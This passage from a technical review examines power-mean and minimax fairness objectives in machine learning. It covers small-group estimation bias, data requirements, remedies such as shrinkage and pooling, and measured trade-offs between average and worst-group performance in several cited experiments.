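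In the bracket with the most schooling and the highest previous earnings, the estimated average gain was 41 dollars, so a planner who cares about the average would offer the programme to everyone. A simpler estimate from the same data, adjusting only for each person's chance of an offer, was a loss of 3,361 dollars, which would lead the same planner to offer it to nobody. Minimising squared regret meant offering it to 63% of the bracket. Kitagawa and colleagues read this as a sign that people in the bracket respond very differently. The calculation leaves out the programme's cost of 774 dollars per person, which would turn the gain of 41 dollars into a loss.

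The other application used 18,304 patients from the International Stroke Trial, which tested aspirin after a stroke. The outcome was whether a patient had died or become dependent on others six months later. The data include 39 characteristics of each patient, but the treatment rules could use only age. The estimated average effect was positive at every age from 39 to 92, so a rule based on the average assigns aspirin to everyone. The squared-regret rule assigned it to between 25% and 75% of patients at most ages, and to close to half of those aged 75 to 85. Kitagawa and colleagues conclude that treating everyone could seriously harm some patients in that age range.

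However, estimation errors can produce fractions like these even when everyone responds in the same way. Suppose a treatment gives everyone the same benefit, so the best rule treats everybody, but the estimated effects contain random errors that follow a bell curve, which makes some estimates negative. If the typical error is as large as the benefit, the uncorrected method treats 96% of people on average in a large class. This falls to 83% when the error is twice the benefit and 69% when it is four times the benefit, and it approaches 50% for very large errors. The correction doesn't solve this problem, because the corrected squares add up to less than zero on average once the typical error exceeds the benefit.

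An analyst can test for this by simulating trial data in which the treatment has the same effect on everyone and fitting the rule to the simulated data. If the simulated fractions look like the real ones, the real ones are not evidence that people respond differently. A doctor should want to see this test before withholding aspirin from half of a group that benefits on average.

### Why small groups look worse off than they are

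The same bias affects any objective that raises an estimated group average to a power. If a group has a true average loss $m$, a standard deviation $\sigma$ and $n$ cases in the data, then on average

$$(\text{estimated loss})^2 = m^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The extra term appears because overestimates add more to the square than underestimates take away. Suppose one case in five has a loss of 2.5 and the others have none. Then the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 1, and the square of the true mean is 0.25.

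| Cases in the group | Average of the estimated square | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 25 | 0.29 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.26 | 4% |
| 400 | 0.2525 | 1% |

With 25 cases, the overstatement is about 50% at $p = 3$ and zero at $p = 1$. So if a large and a small group have the same true loss, the power objective will on average treat the small one as worse off. Dividing a population more finely also increases the overstatement. Splitting 2,500 people into 100 groups of 25 raises the expected average squared group loss by about 16%, even if the groups don't differ.

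This can matter a good deal, as in the mentoring programme, where the estimated harm to higher-SES pupils was 0.221 with a standard error of 0.136. The squared estimate is 0.049 and the squared standard error is 0.018, more than a third as large. Subtracting the squared standard error from the squared estimate raises the best share to mentor at $p = 2$ from 88% to about 92%. This corrects only the higher-SES group, but the same correction for the low-SES group would matter much less because the effect on that group is much larger.

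Training a flexible model can cause the opposite error. The model may fit noise in a small group's few records, so that the group's loss is low in training but high on new data. Cousins calls this overfitting to fairness. In the census-income experiment, Cousins found that it generally grew with $p$, because a larger $p$ gave small groups with high losses more influence on the model.

### How much data the objective needs

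Despite these biases, the power mean of losses is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose there are $g$ groups with $m$ records each, and losses lie between 0 and $r$. Cousins proves that for any exponent of at least 1, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the estimated power mean is within

$$r \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2g/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of the true one. The proof finds a margin of error that covers every group's average at once. The power mean can't be off by more than the largest of these errors.

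With five groups of 1,000 records each, losses between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.051. The number of records per group affects the margin much more than the number of groups does. Having 50 groups instead of five raises it only to 0.062, while having 25 records per group instead of 1,000 raises it to 0.33. The formula applies to one decision fixed in advance. If an analyst uses the same records to pick the best of 1,000 candidate models, the margin for five groups of 1,000 records rises to 0.078.

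When groups have different amounts of data, the exponent affects how large the error in the power mean can be. That error is at most the power mean of the groups' errors. Suppose a group with 1% of the weight has an error of 0.3 and all the others have errors of 0.01. The error in the power mean is then at most about 0.03 at $p = 2$, but it can reach about 0.19 at $p = 10$. A planner who wants a high exponent therefore needs good data on small groups.

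Power means of benefits can be much harder to estimate. In an example from Cousins, everyone in one group receives a benefit of 1, while members of a second, equally large group receive 1 with a small probability $c$ and 0 otherwise. The geometric mean of the two groups' average benefits is $\sqrt{c}$. If $c$ is 0.0004, the geometric mean is 0.02. But a sample of 1,000 people from the second group will probably contain no one who benefited, so it will look the same as a sample from a group with $c = 0$. To estimate the geometric mean to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, the analyst needs about 7,500 records from the second group.

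The problem gets much worse when the second group has a smaller weight, because the geometric mean then rises even more steeply from zero. At a weight of 25%, the same accuracy takes about 19 million records. For the power mean of losses, about 22,000 records from each of the two groups are enough, whatever the weights and the exponent. Cousins later showed that most other power means of benefits need only moderately more data than power means of losses. But the amount of data needed can grow exponentially when one group's weight is tiny or when the exponent is close to zero, the value that gives the geometric mean.

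### Remedies for small groups

At $p = 2$, an analyst can correct for noise in a group's average loss by estimating $\sigma^2/n$ from the group's own records and subtracting it from the squared average loss. The analyst can instead split the group's records at random into two halves and multiply the two average losses, which is right on average because the errors in the two halves are independent. Both estimates are noisy for very small groups, and the first can be negative.

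**Pooling.** Training one model on all groups' data limits how far it can fit chance patterns in a small group's records, because it must also perform well for the other groups. Cousins and colleagues measured this by how closely the models that training could plausibly select can match random noise. In an artificial example, pooling lowered the measure from 0.183 to 0.135 for a group with 500 records, but only from 0.047 to 0.046 for one with 6,500.

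Cousins and colleagues also compared shared and separate models in simulations with three groups that had 75%, 20% and 5% of the data, testing each model on 20,000 new records per group. The shared model almost always did better for the two smaller groups. The smallest group did better with its own model only at the largest sample size, when it had about 1,600 records. The groups were deliberately made similar, so if they needed very different models, separate models would start to do better at smaller sample sizes.

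**Shrinkage** moves a small group's average loss towards the overall average. The group's own average gets a weight of $n/(n+k)$, where $n$ is the number of cases in the group and $k$ is the variance within groups divided by the variance of the groups' true averages. If these variances are 1 and 0.04, $k$ is 25. A group with 25 cases and an average loss of 0.9 then gets an estimate of 0.7 if the overall average is 0.5.

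Squaring the shrunken estimates overcorrects, because they vary less than the true averages do. With these variances and an overall average of 0.5, the squared true averages of groups with 25 cases have a mean of 0.29, compared with 0.33 for the squared raw estimates and 0.27 for the squared shrunken ones. To get 0.29, the analyst has to add the remaining variance of each group's true average, 0.02, to its squared shrunken estimate. Shrinkage also reduces fairness, because a small group that really is badly off will look closer to average than it is.

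**Minimum group sizes.** To keep the overstatement at $p = 2$ below 5%, a group needs at least $20\,\sigma^2/m^2$ cases. For error rates, this is 80 cases if the true rate is 20%, but almost 2,000 if it is 1%, so a single minimum for all problems makes little sense. Leaving out smaller groups would exclude some of the people the objective is meant to protect. Merging them with similar groups keeps their losses in the score but hides the differences between them. Collecting more records, where possible, avoids both problems.

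**Held-out checks.** Records not used in training give an unbiased estimate of each group's average loss, but raising that estimate to a power still introduces bias. Held-out records are also scarce for small groups. Setting aside a fifth of a group's 400 records, for example, leaves only 80 for the check. Rotating the held-out part, as Kitagawa and colleagues do, lets every record contribute to the check. The analyst should report each group's results with a margin of error, so that the planner can tell a badly served group from one with too few records to judge.

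## Measured trade-offs between the average and equity

Researchers measure how a power objective affects average performance by training one model on the plain average loss and another on the power objective, then comparing the two on data held out of training. This gives the effect on a real problem, which worst-case limits don't. Most researchers report accuracy, although the models minimise a loss. Average accuracy can rise as well as fall under the power objective, because the model with the lowest average training loss isn't always the most accurate on new data.

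### Early results from networks of devices

Li and colleagues simulated four networks of devices in 2019 and tuned the exponent separately for each. The table shows the percentage of test cases the models got right, averaged over five random shuffles of the data.

| Data | Exponent p | Average, plain | Average, power | Worst tenth of devices, plain | Worst tenth of devices, power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
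| Vehicle sensors | 6 | 87.3 | 87.7 | 43.0 | 69.9 |
| Artificial data | 2 | 80.8 | 79.0 | 18.8 | 31.1 |
| Tweets | 2 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 15.9 | 23.0 |
| Shakespeare | 1.001 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 39.7 | 42.1 |

The trade-off was best on the vehicle sensor data, where the worst tenth of devices gained 27 points, the best tenth lost less than 2, and the average hardly changed. On the artificial data, the worst tenth gained 12 points and the average fell by 1.8.

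The Shakespeare result, for a model that predicts the next character of a text, is weak evidence for the power objective. At $p = 1.001$, a device with twice the loss of another gets only 0.07% more weight, too little to change the model noticeably. The gain of 2.4 points is about as large as the variation between runs, so chance or some other difference in training is a more likely cause. At $p = 6$, the device with twice the loss would get 32 times the weight, so an exponent that works on one task is a poor guide to the right exponent for another.

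Li and colleagues also compared the power objective with minimax training on two small problems. In the first, a model sorts images of clothes into three kinds, and each kind is a group.

| Objective | Shirts | Pullovers | T-shirts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 66.0 | 84.5 | 85.9 | 78.8 |
| Minimax | 71.4 | 81.0 | 82.1 | 77.8 |
| Power, smaller exponent | 74.2 | 78.9 | 80.4 | 77.8 |
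| Power, larger exponent | 74.7 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 77.1 |

With the larger exponent, accuracy on shirts rose by 8.7 points and accuracy on the other two kinds fell by about 7 points each, a combined loss of 1.6 points for each point gained. Minimax training, which optimizes only for the worst group, raised accuracy on shirts less than either exponent did, and its results varied more between runs. It also took more training rounds. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is that the objective is not smooth, since the group that determines the score can change abruptly from one step to the next.

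The second problem divides people in the Adult census data into those with a doctorate and everyone else. The larger exponent raised accuracy for people with doctorates from 69.9% to 74.4%, compared with 73.0% under minimax. Accuracy for everyone else fell from 83.3% to 82.4%, and average accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

This trade-off looks worse when counted in people. The test set has 181 people with doctorates and 16,100 without. The power objective therefore corrected about 8 errors in the small group and added about 145 in the large one, or about 18 new errors for each one removed. The group that benefited is also the more educated one, so a high error rate does not necessarily mean that a group is disadvantaged in other ways.

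### Who gained in the census-income experiment

Cousins used the same census data in 2021 but divided people into five racial groups and raised $p$ from 1 to 32. Black people gained before Native Americans, who had a higher loss but are a group only a tenth of the size. If the Native American group's loss were 20% higher than the Black group's, its total marginal weight would exceed the Black group's only above a $p$ of about 14.

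The way Cousins scaled the loss determined which groups counted as badly served. Only about 12% of the Black, Native American and "Other" groups earn more than 50,000 dollars, against 25% of White people and 27% of Asian people. A classifier can be right about most members of the first three groups by always predicting a low income. In the main experiment, Cousins multiplied the losses of these groups by a larger number, which made them the high-loss groups. Without the multipliers, White and Asian people had the highest losses, as did men when Cousins grouped people by sex. Raising $p$ then improved the model for those groups on the training data, but made it significantly worse for the groups it already served well.

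The gains were less reliable on new data. With logistic regression, a standard model for predicting probabilities, a higher $p$ improved test results for Black people and Native Americans but not for the "Other" group. That group makes up 0.84% of the 48,842 records, and Cousins held out a tenth of the data for testing, which leaves about 370 people for training and 41 for testing. The model badly overfits this group, a problem described earlier. With 41 people and an error rate of 15%, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the test is too small to measure how much this hurts test results.

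Training minimised a smooth substitute for the error rate, because minimising the error rate itself is too hard computationally. The error rates of high-loss groups still tended to fall as $p$ rose, but unevenly. A planner who cares about errors should therefore check error rates directly instead of relying on the training loss.

### Choosing shared variables for several populations

In the 2026 experiments of *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization*, the populations share a list of six variables, and each trains its own model on them. The eight sets of populations, 73 populations in all, come from public survey, credit and health data. The table gives the gain over a prediction that uses no information about the person, first for the average population and then for the one that gained least.

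| Task | Power mean, alpha = 0 | Minimax method | Ordinary selection on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in children's blood | 0.284 / 0.238 | 0.189 / 0.144 | 0.231 / 0.181 |
| Credit risk | 0.041 / 0.027 | 0.031 / 0.016 | 0.041 / 0.023 |
| Income in a US census survey | 0.689 / 0.530 | 0.092 / 0.049 | 0.675 / 0.529 |
| COVID-19 hospital admissions | 0.731 / 0.333 | unfinished after 24 hours | 0.667 / 0.257 |

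The power mean had the highest average and the highest minimum on all eight sets. Its lead over ordinary selection was sometimes tiny, as in the income survey, where results varied by about 0.05 between runs.

The minimax method did worse even for the populations it is meant to protect, probably because of how it searches rather than because of its goal. It allows variables to be partly selected and rounds each choice to yes or no at the end, whereas the power-mean method tests actual lists of six variables. When the researchers skipped those tests and kept only a first screening, the gain in the worst-served state in the COVID-19 task fell from 0.333 to 0.002.

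Varying alpha while keeping the method fixed isolates the effect of the exponent. As reported earlier, lowering alpha from 0 to −1 raised the lowest gain by about 11% and left the average almost unchanged. One reason the average changed so little is that the states share only the list of six signals. Each state can fit its own model to those signals, so a state whose admissions follow a different pattern conflicts with the others only over which signals to include.

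The worst-served states may have gained because the method chose different signals. At the lower alpha, it more often picked searches about low blood oxygen from the day before, and searches about loss of taste from three and seven days before. The researchers suggest that a wider spread of timings suits states where searches run ahead of hospital admissions by different amounts.

### Deciding whose preferences to collect

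Ding and colleagues measured the effect of the exponent separately from that of a direct weight on one group. They simulated the budget described earlier, which covers real answers to only a fifth of the questions about people's preferences. A person's benefit is 100% minus the average squared error of the labels that describe their preferences. The next table shows, in percentage points, how three successive changes affected that benefit across four collections of artificial people. Three of the nine ranges are given directly in the paper, and the other six are calculated by subtraction from its published figures.

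| Change | Average | Worst-served tenth | Designated tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random questions to the plain average | +4.7 to +4.9 | +4.8 to +5.7 | +4.0 to +5.5 |
| Then double weight for the designated tenth | −0.8 to −0.5 | −2.1 to −1.1 | +9.0 to +10.1 |
| Then an exponent of −5 instead of 1 | +0.4 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.5 | −6.3 to −4.9 |

Choosing questions well helped the worst-served tenth far more than changing the exponent did. With equal weights, lowering the exponent from 1 to −5 raised that tenth's benefit by only 0.08 to 0.29 points. The exponent had a larger effect when the designated group had double weight, which had drawn over a third of the budget to a tenth of the people. As that group's benefits rose, lowering the exponent moved some of that budget back to everyone else.

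Adding 0.5 to every benefit softens the exponent of −5. In the collection for Africa, the average benefit before any real answers was 0.82, and it was 0.77 for the worst-served tenth. The formula then gives a person in that tenth only about 25% more weight than an average person. Squaring their losses would give them 27% more, so the exponent of −5 has much the same effect as $p = 2$ on losses.

Ding and colleagues then trained language models on the collected data and tested how well the models predicted people's preferences. In the two collections where they compared four settings of the weight and the exponent, each measure of benefit differed by at most 0.13 points between settings. Replacing their method with random questions changed these measures by at least 0.37 points. So most of the exponent's effect on the data disappeared after a model was trained on that data. The preferences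 were synthetic, so real people's answers could give different results.

### One gap narrows while others widen

Xu and Dolatabadi returned to the doctorate groups in the Adult data in 2025, with a power applied to each person's loss plus one. They measured three gaps between the groups, in percentage points. The first is the gap in accuracy. The second is the gap in how many people the model predicts to be high earners, and the third is the gap in how many actual high earners it finds. These are the results for logistic regression:

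| Objective | Gap in accuracy | Gap in predicted high earners | Gap in high earners found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 17.5 | 28.5 | 10.4 |
| Power 2 | 15.9 | 31.5 | 13.1 |
| Power 3 | 14.5 | 34.5 | 16.0 |
| Minimax | 8.1 | 48.3 | 32.2 |

As the objective put more emphasis on high losses, the accuracy gap shrank and the other two gaps grew. A small neural network gave the same pattern. The likely explanation is that people with doctorates are more often high earners, so the model becomes more accurate about them by predicting a high income for more of them. If a lender used these predictions, the model with the smaller accuracy gap would favour the better-educated group more strongly.

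Other data can give the opposite result. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) compares training methods on six measures of unfairness, including all three kinds of gap in the table. Minimax training was fairer than uniform sampling on all six. The paper's own method, which searches for the group weights that do best on a measure the user chooses, also did well on all six. A planner who cares about a particular gap therefore has to measure it, and may do better to target it directly than to rely on raising losses to a power.

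Xu and Dolatabadi also found that the power objective beat the plain average on average accuracy, both on the Adult data and on data about criminal defendants. Faster training may partly explain this. At a loss of 0.5 and a power of 3, their formula multiplies each gradient by 2.25, so with the same step size and a fixed number of steps, the model learns faster than one trained on the plain average. A fair comparison would tune the step size for each objective. On the defendants' data, the power objective with a neural network even beat minimax training for the worse-served sex. They attribute this to minimax training failing to reach its best solution.

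### Moderate settings and minimax on new data

Minimax should protect the worst-off group best if the planner knows every group's true loss. With estimated losses it often doesn't, as the results on clothing images suggested. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (Xu, Yang and Wood, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence. Principal component analysis compresses a long record into a few numbers that allow the best possible reconstruction. A group's loss is its average reconstruction error, and its regret is the extra error compared with a compression built for that group alone.

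One alternative to a power mean adds a multiple of the highest group regret to the average loss. As the multiple grows, this objective moves from the plain average to minimax regret, as a power of regret does when $p$ grows.

The data come from wrist sensors that 6,055 Americans wore for about a week. Xu and colleagues turned each person's activity into 288 five-minute averages over a day, compressed these to two numbers, and compared four age groups with equal weights. They repeated the procedure on 30 random splits, each time training on 80% of the people and testing on the rest. The table shows median changes from ordinary principal component analysis.

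| Multiple on the highest regret | Fall in highest regret, training data | Fall in highest regret, test data | Rise in average loss, test data | Splits where highest regret fell on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.7% | 18.5% | 0.05% | 29 of 30 |
| 0.2 | 38.2% | 24.8% | 0.15% | 27 of 30 |
| 0.4 | 39.8% | 24.9% | 0.18% | 28 of 30 |
| Minimax regret | 41.5% | 23.3% | 0.24% | 26 of 30 |

Minimax regret did best on the training data. On the test data it did slightly worse than a multiple of 0.4 and lowered average performance more. The 1.6-point difference is small compared with the variation between splits, so these data alone don't establish that 0.4 is better.

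A simulation provides stronger evidence because Xu and colleagues knew the true regrets. They gave one group 135 records and another 15, weighted the groups by size, and ran the simulation 2,000 times. The highest true regret averaged 2.85 under ordinary analysis, 2.72 with a multiple of 0.025, and 4.13 under minimax regret. The small multiple did better than both alternatives in 95% of the repetitions. Minimax regret treats an estimate based on 15 records as being as reliable as one based on 135.

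The advantage depended on the weights. When both groups had equal weight, ordinary analysis relied heavily on the 15 records, and its highest regret was 4.35. Minimax regret reduced this to 4.13, and no multiple did noticeably better. A moderate setting helps most when the plain average draws on much more reliable data than is available for the worst-off group.

The small rises in average loss fit the earlier point that the average changes little near its lowest value. Xu and colleagues prove that the first reductions in the highest regret barely raise the average loss, as long as a small change in the compression can reduce that regret. When no small change can, small multiples leave the compression unchanged.

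Average performance can worsen only slightly even when regret shifts substantially between groups. At a multiple of 0.1, the regret of the 6–17 age group fell by about 54 units, from 291 to 237, while the regrets of the three older groups rose by 24, 22 and 18. The older groups' combined regret rose by about 1.2 units for each unit the youngest group's fell, a much better ratio than the 18 errors for one in the census data.

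### Levelling down in trained models

The power objective's guarantee against levelling down covers only losses measured in training. On new data, a model trained with it can still leave everyone worse off than a model trained on the plain average. Cousins cites work by Hu and Chen (2020) and by Kasy and Abebe (2021) in which tightening a fairness constraint lowered even the disadvantaged group's welfare. Those results concern rules that require equal treatment or equal outcomes across groups, and such rules lack this guarantee.

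Theory is somewhat reassuring about objectives without such rules, and even about some that penalise gaps. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) proves that, in a model with two groups, changing the objective's weights cannot raise both groups' losses at once. The proof assumes that each group's cost rises ever more steeply over the relevant range, and it applies only to the optimal solution, which a training run may not find.

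Minimax training on small samples produced the clearest failures in the experiments. When Xu and colleagues simulated groups of 120 and 30 records, weighted by size, minimax regret raised the average loss from 48.14 under ordinary analysis to 48.39 and the highest regret from 2.08 to 2.20, although the better-off group may have gained. In the wrist-sensor data, also weighted by group size, minimax regret raised the highest regret on the test data in 7 of the 30 splits.

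In the same simulations, moderate settings had the opposite effect. With groups of 135 and 15 records, the small multiple improved both the average loss and the highest regret in 70% of repetitions. This happens because ordinary analysis is also affected by chance patterns in the training data, and a mild emphasis on the worst-off group can offset some of them. These results are about a penalty on regret, so they support a moderate exponent only by analogy. Li and colleagues' finding that finite exponents beat minimax for the worst group on both small problems is also consistent with using a moderate exponent.

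Minimax can allow levelling down even with perfect data. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) describes a remedy by Martinez and colleagues, who minimize the worst-group loss only among models that no other model beats for every group. This avoids needless harm to other groups but doesn't help with small samples.

### What to report

Anyone judging a model trained on a power objective needs enough figures to see who gained, who lost and how certain the changes are. A report should include:

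- Each group's size, loss and regret, in the units of the original loss. Regret needs the loss beside it, because a group can have almost no regret and still get poor predictions. The report should also name the models that set the baseline, since, as Konti and colleagues define it, zero regret means only that nothing better is achievable within that class of models.
- The average and the worst group's result, with the group weights behind the average. Averages over people and averages over groups can move in opposite directions.
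- The same figures for a model trained on the plain average, with its step size and other settings tuned just as carefully. Results for minimax and for one or two nearby exponents show whether the choice of exponent matters.
- The number of people who gained and lost. In the doctorate example, a rise of 4.5 points for one group and a fall of 0.9 for the other come to 8 people and 145.
- Any other gap that the decision could widen, such as the share of each group that the model approves.
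- Results on records used neither for training nor for choosing the exponent, with a margin of error for each group.

Maximin Relative Improvement suggests another measure, the share of its possible improvement that each group received. Suppose a group's loss is 1.0 without the model, 0.7 with it and 0.6 with the best model for that group. Its regret is 0.1, and it received 75% of its possible improvement. A second group, whose loss fell from 0.2 to 0.15 but would have been 0.05 with its best model, has the same regret but received only a third of its possible improvement.

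Li and colleagues report 74.4% accuracy for people with doctorates, plus or minus 0.9 points. That range covers the variation from repeating the training with different starting points, but not the chance involved in which 181 people are in the test set. For a new sample of that size, the margin is about plus or minus 6 points, which is larger than the 4.5-point gain.

Comparing two models on the same people is more precise, because people whom both models classify the same way cancel out. The report should then give the number of people on whom the models disagree. A net gain of 8 people is hard to explain by chance only if the models disagree on fewer than roughly 16 of the 181.
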